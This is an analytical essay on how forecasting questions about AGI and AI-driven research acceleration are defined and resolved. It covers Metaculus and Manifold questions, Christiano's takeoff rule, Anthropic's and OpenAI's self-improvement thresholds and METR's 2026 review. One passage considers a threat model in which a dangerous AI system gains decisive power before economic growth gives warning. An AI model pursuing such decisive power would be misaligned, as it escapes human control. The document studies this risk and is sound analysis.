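Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. The passing of time explains this shift better than growing scepticism about AI among forecasters.

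At the end of August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance that it would resolve before 19 April 2027. If the probability between those dates was spread evenly, the chance of resolution before 26 July 2026 was about 36%. The question was still unresolved on that date. Removing the expired 36% and scaling up the rest moves the median to the middle of 2029, even with no new information about AI. The actual median in July 2026 was 23 August 2028, almost a year earlier.

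This comparison is rough because the question can resolve to a date in the past. Under the original criteria, the answer is the date when a system later judged to qualify was first publicly described. A forecaster who suspects that an existing model would pass has reason to leave some probability on past dates, which would make the median earlier. Either way, the later median is not evidence that forecasters had lost confidence in AI.

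Forecasts on the stricter question support this reading. In October 2025, Anthony's question page showed only a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before mid-October 2028, so the forecast lost little probability when the next nine months passed without it. By July 2026, the median for general AI had moved eight months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI had moved ten months later. A general loss of confidence in AI should have moved both medians later.

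The outdated conditions help explain the drift because they keep the question open. A forecaster who thinks models can already do everything on the list still has to predict when someone will prove it. Readers cannot tell from the medians how many forecasters reason this way and how many think models would still fail one of the tests.

The two questions also set different human standards. A typical college-educated person should find every task in the weaker question easy, while every task in the stricter one should be possible for "at least some humans." IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes disagreement among researchers about which tasks should count and which humans should set the standard.

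Stricter tasks do not guarantee a better question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that satisfies the stricter question will seem too limited to be called strong AGI. The market stood at 76%, which is weak evidence because only a handful of people had traded and its creator decides the outcome largely by personal judgement. Still, its existence shows that some forecasters put little trust in a list of tests.

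### Shared definitions and successor tests

In 2019, the forecasting group Parallel published *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* so that question writers would not each have to solve several of these problems themselves. It supplies standard definitions, which a writer can adopt by adding a short tag with the version number. The question then keeps that definition even if the Dictionary changes. A similar rule for the weakly general AI question would have kept its limit on SAT exams from disappearing while people were forecasting.

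Under the entry for "automatable", a job qualifies once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, after up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. Two forecasters who use this definition will at least be forecasting the same thing. But for a worker who costs $50,000 a year, the machine may cost as much as $500 million, so the definition measures technical possibility and has almost no bearing on whether an employer would buy the machine.

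The group also released an open database of 76 questions about AI and a list of mistakes its members had made or seen in earlier questions.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Readers give a term different meanings. | "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" |
| Underspecification | The criteria overlook a possible outcome. | Speech recognition beats humans in business meetings but not elsewhere. |
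| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but not the intention. | A government nationalises General Motors to save its car factories, and so acquires an AI lab. |
| Trivial pathway | Something unrelated decides most of the outcome. | Nobody capable enters the *Angry Birds* contest. |
| Badly chosen number | The answer is nearly certain or depends on odd cases. | A question requires the automation of 100% of jobs, not 99.999%. |
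| Bad incentives | The best-scoring forecast differs from the forecaster's belief. | Nobody will be there to collect a score if the world ends. |

The same mistakes recur in questions about a jump. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a question with only a 90% threshold is underspecified, because it leaves out which harness to use. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is a badly chosen number for a benchmark that has existed for three years. The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement creates a trivial pathway in the weakly general AI question, since much of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will set up the game.

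The database's main remedy for a test that disappears is to name a successor in advance. One question asks whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. A result on the task suite from a 2019 paper by the AI company DeepMind would resolve it. The question could also resolve YES if a council of experts were 95% confident that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried, or that a result on another benchmark was just as impressive.

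The clause about what a lab could do if it tried would help most with the weakly general AI question, because that question would no longer depend on a developer caring about the list. The clause about other benchmarks would have helped a question based on SWE-bench Verified, since the experts could have turned to a better set of programming problems. But both clauses require forecasters to predict the experts' opinions as well as the progress of AI, and the experts have to decide whether 70% on one test is as impressive as 60% on another. The common scale behind the ECI could make that comparison less arbitrary if enough models have taken both tests.

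Successor clauses also do not prevent a score from overstating progress in the underlying skill. A threshold question depends only on the best result on a test, and the model with the best result is often the one that its developer has fitted most closely to that test. The database's compilers acknowledge this weakness and had found no good general way to correct for it. A writer can reduce the overstatement by requiring a result on problems that the developer has never seen. In practice, this means finding an independent organisation that will keep such problems secret and still be running the test at the deadline.

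## Definitions by research speed and economic growth

Maintaining a secret test until the deadline takes money and a willing organisation. Some researchers and developers instead look at whether AI makes economies grow faster or speeds up AI research. These measures have no maximum score, but economic output figures arrive late, developers keep their research data private, and several causes can produce the same speed-up.

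### Four years before one

Christiano's rule depends on whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), while doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The table applies the rule to two invented paths of world output.

| Year | Growth, gradual path | Output, gradual path | Growth, abrupt path | Output, abrupt path |
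|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 147 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 30% | 191 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 45% | 277 | 5% | 122 |
| 7 | 70% | 470 | 30% | 158 |
| 8 | 110% | 987 | 110% | 332 |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles between years 2 and 6, from 109 to 277. This happens before the one-year doubling in year 8, so the path counts as slow under the rule. On the abrupt path, output grows by only 45% in the four years up to year 7, so the path counts as fast. People on that path would still get some warning, because growth in year 7 is ten times the normal rate.

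A fast takeoff in this sense would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) extends the rule to any period, testing whether output always doubled within 4*n* years before it first doubled within *n*. Estimates of world output going back to prehistory show only two apparent exceptions. One was a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, less certain because the records are sparse, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because slower doublings came before it.

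The rule can still classify perfectly smooth AI progress as fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can replace human workers completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output *a* grows by a factor of *g* every year. Total output first doubles within a year when

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

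At the start of that year, total output is (*g* − 1)/(*g* − 2). Four years earlier it was close to 1, because AI output was tiny. A four-year doubling has therefore come first only if (*g* − 1)/(*g* − 2) is at least about 2, which means *g* is at most about 3.

If AI output triples every year, it goes from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years, and a little human growth is enough to complete the doubling of total output. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when total output is only 12.5% above its starting level. AI output grows exponentially in both cases, with no jump, so classifying growth as fast doesn't establish that capability jumped.

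Metaculus has collected forecasts on Christiano's rule since March 2018, when it opened *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In April 2025, the community forecast was 57%, from 221 forecasters. A related question by Kiely, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), asks whether any such interval will occur before 2050. In October 2025, the forecast on Kiely's question was 43%, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast on the first question, still 57% at the time.

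A slow takeoff before 2050 requires a four-year doubling before 2050, so it cannot be more likely than that doubling. The forecasts are consistent if people answering the ordering question assume that one of the doublings will eventually happen. If their 57% forecast also applies to doublings before 2050, the chance of a slow takeoff by then is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 25%, and the chance of a fast one is about 18%. In the remaining 57% of cases, output doesn't double within four years before 2050. These estimates are rough because different people answered the two questions, but treating the 57% forecast as the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would overestimate that chance by more than a factor of two.

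### Output may respond too late

World output is a late indicator of AI capability because companies have to buy, install and learn to use a new system before it can raise production. On the abrupt path, a resolver would have to wait until the end of year 8, and then for the statistics, to confirm the one-year doubling. By then, the capability behind it might have existed for years.

Some critics go further and argue that the most important events could come before growth speeds up. A dangerous AI system, or a state using one, might gain decisive power without first making factories and offices more productive. In a loose historical parallel, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth did not pick up strongly until the nineteenth century. Christiano replies that AI systems too weak to be decisive would already be useful enough to raise growth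 noticeably. If he is right, faster growth would give some warning. The rule cannot settle this disagreement in time for anyone to prepare, because the evidence would arrive at the same time as the event.

Price statistics can also hide a jump. Suppose consumers spend half their money on goods that AI can make and half on goods that it cannot. If the AI-made goods become ten times cheaper, the same basket costs 55% of its old price, so the same spending buys 1.8 times as much. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, it buys just under twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do therefore changes measured output by only about 10%, at least until statisticians update the basket.

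The opposite error is also possible, because the rule does not require AI to cause the growth. After a war or depression that halved world output, a full recovery within four years would count as a doubling. A question writer can prevent this by requiring output to double from its previous peak.

### Three years of progress in one

Research speed should respond earlier than economic output. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether AI would greatly accelerate AI research. The participants were eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records on general forecasting questions.

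The survey measured progress by the increase in effective compute, which is the factor by which developers would have had to increase an older model's computing power to match a newer one, using the older model's algorithms and about three months of adaptation. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

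Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That is three times the earlier rate. The table gives the median forecasts, first unconditional and then conditional on AI reaching a particular level.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
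| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some far more sceptical |

The month-long projects closed most of the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to surpass humans on it by 2027. One participant thought developers would train for its fixed tasks, and another doubted that it captured the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires.

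The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it had arrived and doubted that energy use would be transformed, citing physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

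The medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by factors of thousands. METR also found signs that participants interpreted the acceleration differently, despite the long definition. Measurement alone couldn't resolve the question either, because nobody is going to train a huge model with 2018 algorithms to see how it performs. The definition therefore relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models are equally good.

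The survey is about research automation, but its acceleration question doesn't require automation to be the cause. Effective compute includes computing power that developers buy, so a burst of spending could make the question resolve YES. Participants thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

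### What Anthropic and OpenAI count as an acceleration

Developers have written similar definitions into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. Its models could be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

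- **Size.** Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to AI research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- **Cause.** It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

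The three generations apply only to the baseline. The policy sets no minimum duration for the doubling. Because of the words "or expect", Anthropic can meet the threshold before the doubling happens.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. On the same baseline, the threefold acceleration in the pilot survey would mean 729-fold growth.

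Anthropic has had to clarify the threshold repeatedly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in the April version. In the July version, it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

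The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. Developers revise these policies often, so a question based on one of these thresholds has to name the version.

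These definitions require different amounts of extra progress. One year at Anthropic's doubled rate puts AI one year ahead of the old trend. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's fivefold rate also gives a one-year lead, because 15 months of progress happen in three. The pilot survey requires six years of progress in two, which is a four-year lead. The leads are not strictly comparable because the baselines differ, but the definitions are different enough to need separate forecasts.

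### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A doubled rate of progress and a doubling caused by AI are different events, because the first compares the present with the past and the second compares it with a present in which researchers have no AI help. The two are related by

observed speed-up = effect of AI × effect of everything else.

Suppose a developer's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. Because the developer has also hired many more people and bought more computers, its score would have risen by 18 without AI help. Its rate of progress has doubled, but AI has made it only about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At another company, the score still rises by 10 points a year, but without AI it would now rise by only 5 because the easy improvements have run out. AI has doubled that company's rate of progress, even though a chart of its scores shows no change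 in the trend.

Neither company meets the threshold under Anthropic's July wording. The first fails because AI accounts for only 2 of the 10 extra points, and the second fails because progress has not sped up. If the question were only "Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?", it would resolve YES for the second company.

To measure the observed speed-up, an outsider needs dated scores for all of a company's models, including unreleased ones. The pace without AI is harder to establish because nobody can observe it. An outsider would need records of computing power, staff numbers and how researchers spend their time, and evidence of who made each important advance. The best test would be to randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without AI, but even that would measure the speed of individual projects, not of the company's overall progress. Anthropic's policy doesn't require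 proof, only that a substantial AI contribution be plausible. This suits an early warning, but two careful resolvers could disagree about what is plausible.

### The assessments of November 2026

Anthropic concluded in April that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published different findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

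A trend-break question could resolve YES if it included internal models but NO if it were limited to released ones. The released models alone were consistent with Anthropic's September view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time step, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a reasonable reading of the public data. But Anthropic had trained three more models between July and October, and adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

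METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. If AI caused just over half of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.45, so AI made progress only 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If AI caused the entire increase, the factor is 1.9. A question about whether AI alone had doubled the pace would therefore resolve NO on METR's central estimate, but could resolve YES at the upper end of the interval.

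Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express, users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. Under the assumptions discussed earlier, a 12-fold productivity gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's conversion and 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's. METR's estimate is compatible with an AI effect of 1.6 times, but its central value is not compatible with one of 2.7. Either progress responds less to productivity than Greenblatt assumed, or the staff overestimated their gains.

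METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

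Anthropic's position changed within days. In an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, it said it might soon meet the threshold but had not identified any current model that did. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model did not meet the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

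Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* why the last two statements are compatible. The system card covers one model, whereas the conclusion in the filing is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". The words "or expect" in the policy therefore decided the outcome. A question asking whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met by 15 November would resolve YES, but if the question required a released model to meet the threshold, the system card would point to NO.

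The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic believes the pace of progress has doubled, but weaker evidence that it has. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose risks, which may make them more willing to announce that a threshold has been met. METR's findings support the announcement but don't confirm it, because the interval for the speed-up extends well below 2.

OpenAI's closest published statement is that it is "making strong progress" towards its target of building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. An AI researcher might meet one of the conditions for OpenAI's Critical level, but progress towards building one does not show that OpenAI has reached either level.

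### Who can check the answer

METR's investigation is unusual because Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. Outsiders still cannot verify the most important conclusions, because Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers accelerate. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

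The table compares the definitions on the points that matter most to a resolver.

| Definition | Measure | Delay | Data source | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's rule | World output | At least a year after rapid growth begins, plus time for statistics | Economic statistics | Anyone |
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | Effective compute | Two years, plus time for judging | Comparisons of old and new models | A panel that would have to be set up |
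| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capability and the cause of its growth | Possibly none, because an expected doubling counts | Internal scores, research records and forecasts | Anthropic and reviewers to whom it gives access |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical level by speed | Time needed for a generation of improvement | Several months | Internal scores and development dates | OpenAI, and outsiders in part once it releases the models |

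A question writer who wants an early answer therefore has to depend on AI developers. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden capability gains, and expect outsiders' estimates of it from indirect signals to be far less reliable than the developers' own. They recommend that developers start recording this acceleration in a standard format, which would let a resolver compare companies. But a developer that publishes its figures when others don't may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers agree on common measurements or that governments arrange for them to share the data.

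## Leaving the decision to forecasters or judges

Question writers who cannot get developers' data and distrust any single benchmark can rely on forecasters or judges instead. Some writers count a jump when forecasts about advanced AI change sharply, because a jump should surprise people who follow the subject. Others appoint judges to decide after the deadline. Both approaches avoid a fixed technical threshold, but the answer depends on who the forecasters or judges are and what influences them.

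### Tripling the odds

Tamay's Metaculus question *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* takes the first approach. It tracks the forecast on another Metaculus question, Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), which tests for parity by comparing a machine with three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. Expert interviewers give all of them the same exam questions over two hours, and try to choose questions that favour the humans. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* copies this test.

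Tamay's question resolves YES if the odds of parity at least triple within any two-month period before it closes. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast. A forecast of 60% therefore means odds of 1.5 to 1, and tripling them gives 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. In general, the forecast has to rise from *p* to

*q* = 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

Odds are a good measure to use because the threshold then requires evidence of the same strength from any starting point. If some news is three times as likely in a world where parity arrives by 2040 as in a world where it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule it should triple the odds, whatever they were before.

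But tripling the odds adds very few percentage points when the forecast is already high. In November 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question was 96%, or odds of 24 to 1. Tripling those odds to 72 to 1 would raise the forecast by only 2.6 points, to 98.6%.

The distant deadline also makes the forecast insensitive to some large surprises. If an advance convinced everyone that parity would arrive in 2028 instead of 2036, the chance of parity before 2040 might barely change. Manifold's version of the question has a 2030 deadline and once stood at 74%, so the same advance could move it much further. A question that asks for a date, like Metaculus' questions about general AI, would show the change directly. One option in a Manifold market about 2026 depends on whether Metaculus predicts, at some point that year, that general AI will arrive before 2030.

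### Why a high forecast will probably go higher

Even without a jump, a forecast that starts high is likely to reach a slightly higher level. If well-calibrated forecasts start at 60% on 1,000 questions, about 600 of the questions will resolve YES. Some of these forecasts later reach 81.8%, and if they are still well calibrated at that moment, 81.8% of their questions will resolve YES. Only about 600 questions resolve YES in total, so at most 600/0.818, or about 733, of the forecasts can reach 81.8%.

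The same reasoning applies to any starting forecast *p* and higher level *q*. The chance that the forecast reaches *q*, multiplied by *q*, cannot exceed *p*, so that chance is at most *p*/*q*. The table shows this limit for tripled odds.

| Starting forecast | Forecast after tripling | Rise in points | Maximum chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 | 40% |
| 30% | 56.3% | 26.3 | 53% |
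| 60% | 81.8% | 21.8 | 73% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 12.3 | 87% |
| 96% | 98.6% | 2.6 | 97% |

If forecasters keep updating until the outcome is known, the actual chance of going from 96% to 98.6% is also at least 96%, because the forecast has to pass 98.6% on its way to 100% whenever parity arrives in time. A calibrated forecaster should therefore expect to reach that level, and only the two-month limit makes a YES less than nearly certain.

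That limit measures the speed of the change imperfectly. If the odds slightly less than triple every two months, they rise almost 729-fold in a year. A forecast could then go from 10% to nearly 99% without the question resolving YES.

A temporary dip can cause the opposite error because any two-month period counts. If the forecast falls from 96.4% to 90% and recovers within two months, its odds triple during the recovery and the question resolves YES, even though the forecast is back where it began. The same reasoning, applied to NO resolutions, shows that a calibrated forecast of 96% has up to a 40% chance of falling to 90% at some point. From there, it has up to a 93% chance of reaching 96.4%. The chance of a fall and recovery could therefore be as high as 37%, before allowing for the time limit. Tamay's question allows many starting points, so the limit *p*/*q* for any one of them does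 not cap the overall chance of a YES resolution.

### How a forecast can move without news

The odds can also triple without anyone learning anything new about AI. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median of each user's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose five equally weighted forecasts are 90%, 90%, 96%, 99% and 99%. If the two lowest expire, the median rises from 96% to 99% and the odds more than quadruple.

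By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. On Anthony's question, which opened in December 2016 and closes in January 2035, that is about 22 months. If many people forecast in response to the same event and then lose interest, Metaculus will withdraw their forecasts at about the same time.

New participants can move the median too. In October 2024, Anthony's question had 1,386 forecasters and a median of 97.5%. Thirteen months later it had about 2,800 forecasters and a median of 96%, so the odds had fallen from 39:1 to 24:1. To tell whether the original forecasters became less confident or the newcomers were more sceptical, someone would have to compare the same people's forecasts over time.

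The method of combining forecasts can matter even more. The mean forecast in October 2024 was 83.2%, or odds of about 5 to 1. Using the median instead would have increased the odds almost eightfold.

Metaculus could cause a similar shift by changing which users it includes in its combined forecasts, which currently leave out bots by default. That choice may become more important as AI forecasters improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated that the best of them would score around 31 by July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals.

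Forecasters may also have a reason to move the forecast deliberately. Someone who believes 96% but reports 99% lowers her expected score on the parity question by about 3.7 points if she keeps that forecast for the question's whole lifetime. Metaculus spreads the score over time, so doing it for two months lowers her expected score by only about 0.03 points. If she has forecast 80% on Tamay's question, her score there can differ by up to 200 points between a YES and a NO. One person can rarely move a median, but a coordinated group might, and its members would lose almost no points by doing so.

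Forecasts can reveal a surprise only if someone asked the right question early enough. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, counts DeepMind's AlphaStar as a surprise because it beat a professional *StarCraft* player in January 2019, when forecasters expected to wait another six months. The essay records no surprise for DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold had already scored 87 on the relevant measure when Metaculus asked when a program would reach 90, so the lack of surprise is weak evidence that its progress was ordinary. The essay acknowledges that it set no threshold for surprise in advance.

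### A question that lost half its test

Tamay tried to guard against misleading movements by requiring the odds to triple in two combined forecasts, the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction. The Metaculus Prediction used a statistical model to adjust and weight each user's forecasts, so a wave of newcomers should have found it harder to shift. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores (average squared errors) of 0.108 and 0.107.

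Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows it only in a separate tool, the Aggregation Explorer. In December 2024, Tamay's question on Metaculus was unresolved, with a community forecast of 80% from 526 forecasters. A year later, the copy on Manifold was still trading, at 76%.

If Metaculus no longer updates the second forecast, no later advance in AI can produce a YES under a literal reading of the criteria. Metaculus' general rules allow its administrators to replace an obsolete source with an equivalent or to annul the question. The Community Prediction is the obvious replacement, but the question already uses it, so the substitution would remove one of the two conditions. A forecast of 80% could be reasonable if the administrators make this substitution and far too high if they read the criteria literally, so it combines a view about AI with a guess about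 what the administrators will do.

### A council of experts

Judges can deal with such changes as they arise, if the criteria give them the authority. Parallel, which created the AI Forecasting Dictionary, launched a trial version of an AI Forecasting Resolution Council for this purpose. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them for a verdict.

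The council would consider what a competent lab could build if it tried, a standard also found in the clauses in Parallel's question database. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that, by 2020, a program would learn to play the board game Othello better than any human by playing only against itself. By 2020 the methods to do this very probably existed, but nobody had bothered to build the program. Someone resolving the question literally would have to answer NO, but the council could answer YES.

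The council could also compare results on different benchmarks and interpret terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge". For a question about a jump, the judges could decide whether a result on a replacement test was as far ahead of trend as the question required.

The main drawback is that judging takes experts' time. A verdict on how much human work AI has automated, for example, might require a small research project. Parallel planned to choose among requests if the council received too many, so a question writer could not be certain of getting a verdict. Asking forecasters to predict the judges' opinions also works well only if those opinions are no harder to predict than the underlying event, and if the judges will know more by the deadline than forecasters know now.

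Parallel suggested drawing judges at random for each verdict, which would make them harder to lobby, and it set up a public database of decisions. Using several judges also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each of five judges independently has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Adding judges would not remove a bias they all share. For example, judges who already know about an advance may all remember it as more predictable than it was.

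Judges can guard against hindsight by writing down, before the question opens, what result they expect by the deadline and how large a departure would surprise them. They can then compare the outcome with that record. Random selection doesn't solve conflicts of interest either, because many people with the right expertise work for AI developers or own shares in them. The criteria would need to require disclosure of such interests and exclude anyone whose employer's model is under review, even if that leaves a smaller and less expert pool.

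Metaculus has Resolution Councils, each made up of one or more people named in the question's criteria. It reserves them for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. The members choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. Because the judges are named in advance, forecasters can study their views, but anyone who wants to influence the outcome also knows whom to approach.

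### The question writer as judge

Having question writers decide the outcome themselves takes fewer resources. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, Jacob Pfau asked whether an AI system would beat Metaculus' combined forecast before 2026. If no experiment settled the matter, the market would resolve to his "subjective credence" that an engineer could achieve this in four months with an existing AI model. For example, if he were 70% confident, each YES share would pay 70% of its full value in play money.

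This avoids forcing uncertain evidence into a YES or NO, and it takes only one person's time. But traders are then partly betting on Pfau's future opinion. He could form that opinion after seeing the market price and reading traders' arguments, and a trader who knew how he thinks would have an advantage over one who knew only about AI.

Pfau tried to prevent a conflict of interest by promising not to trade. He later wrote in the Manifold comments that he regretted the promise, but he gave no sign of breaking it. He also proposed adding that the AI should do better on average on at least half of Metaculus' questions. A trader replied that the original wording implied all questions, and Pfau agreed. Such discussion helps traders who read it, but those who bought earlier may have been betting on different terms.

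Clarifications can change a question even more. In a Manifold market on predictions from the scenario *AI 2027*, a trader asked how the creator would judge whether AI "can do everything taught by a CS degree". The creator answered that this would require an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. This is a different test, because an engineer's job includes work that a computer science degree doesn't teach, and AI can have a capability before there is a consensus that it does.

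Some creators let outsiders decide the outcome. Two named people, for example, decide a market on the Mathematical Olympiad. The creator of Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common* promised to follow the verdict of the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews, even if he disagreed with it. He felt free to bet because he had no power over the outcome. But the market is about one of Toews' own predictions for 2026, so Toews would be judging whether he was right. This replaces the creator's financial interest with Toews' interest in looking right.

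### Asking a panel which scenario came true

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a later vote by many experts instead of a single judge. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it wrote descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as "best matching" the actual level of progress.

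In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cancer cures on its own. Respondents had to consider what AI could do, whether or not people had adopted it.

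In its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of the slow scenario and a 23% chance of the rapid one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents had predicted each scenario's share of a vote, not its probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean they have a 55% chance of winning.

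Calculations by titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* made the disagreement clearer. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average vote share across all the futures a respondent considers possible. In the special case where she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, this average equals her probability of rapid progress, so if she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, her best answer is 23%.

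If the panel can disagree or make mistakes, the numbers differ. The table shows the answers of a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The first two rows follow titotal's examples, and the third uses a similar assumption about how the panel would split.

| Question | Assumption about the panel | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes? | The vote is wrong 10% of the time, in either direction. | 28% |
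| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 90% choose it after rapid progress, and 20% do otherwise. | 36% |

Working backwards from a published vote share to respondents' beliefs is just as uncertain. Under the assumption in the last row, someone who predicts that 23% will choose "rapid" thinks rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If the panel were slower to recognise rapid progress, the same answer could imply a chance above 23%. The institute would need to know what respondents thought of the panel to work out their beliefs about AI.

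Respondents may not have made any of these calculations. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted he had misread it. titotal suspects others did too, since the report described the question in more than one way.

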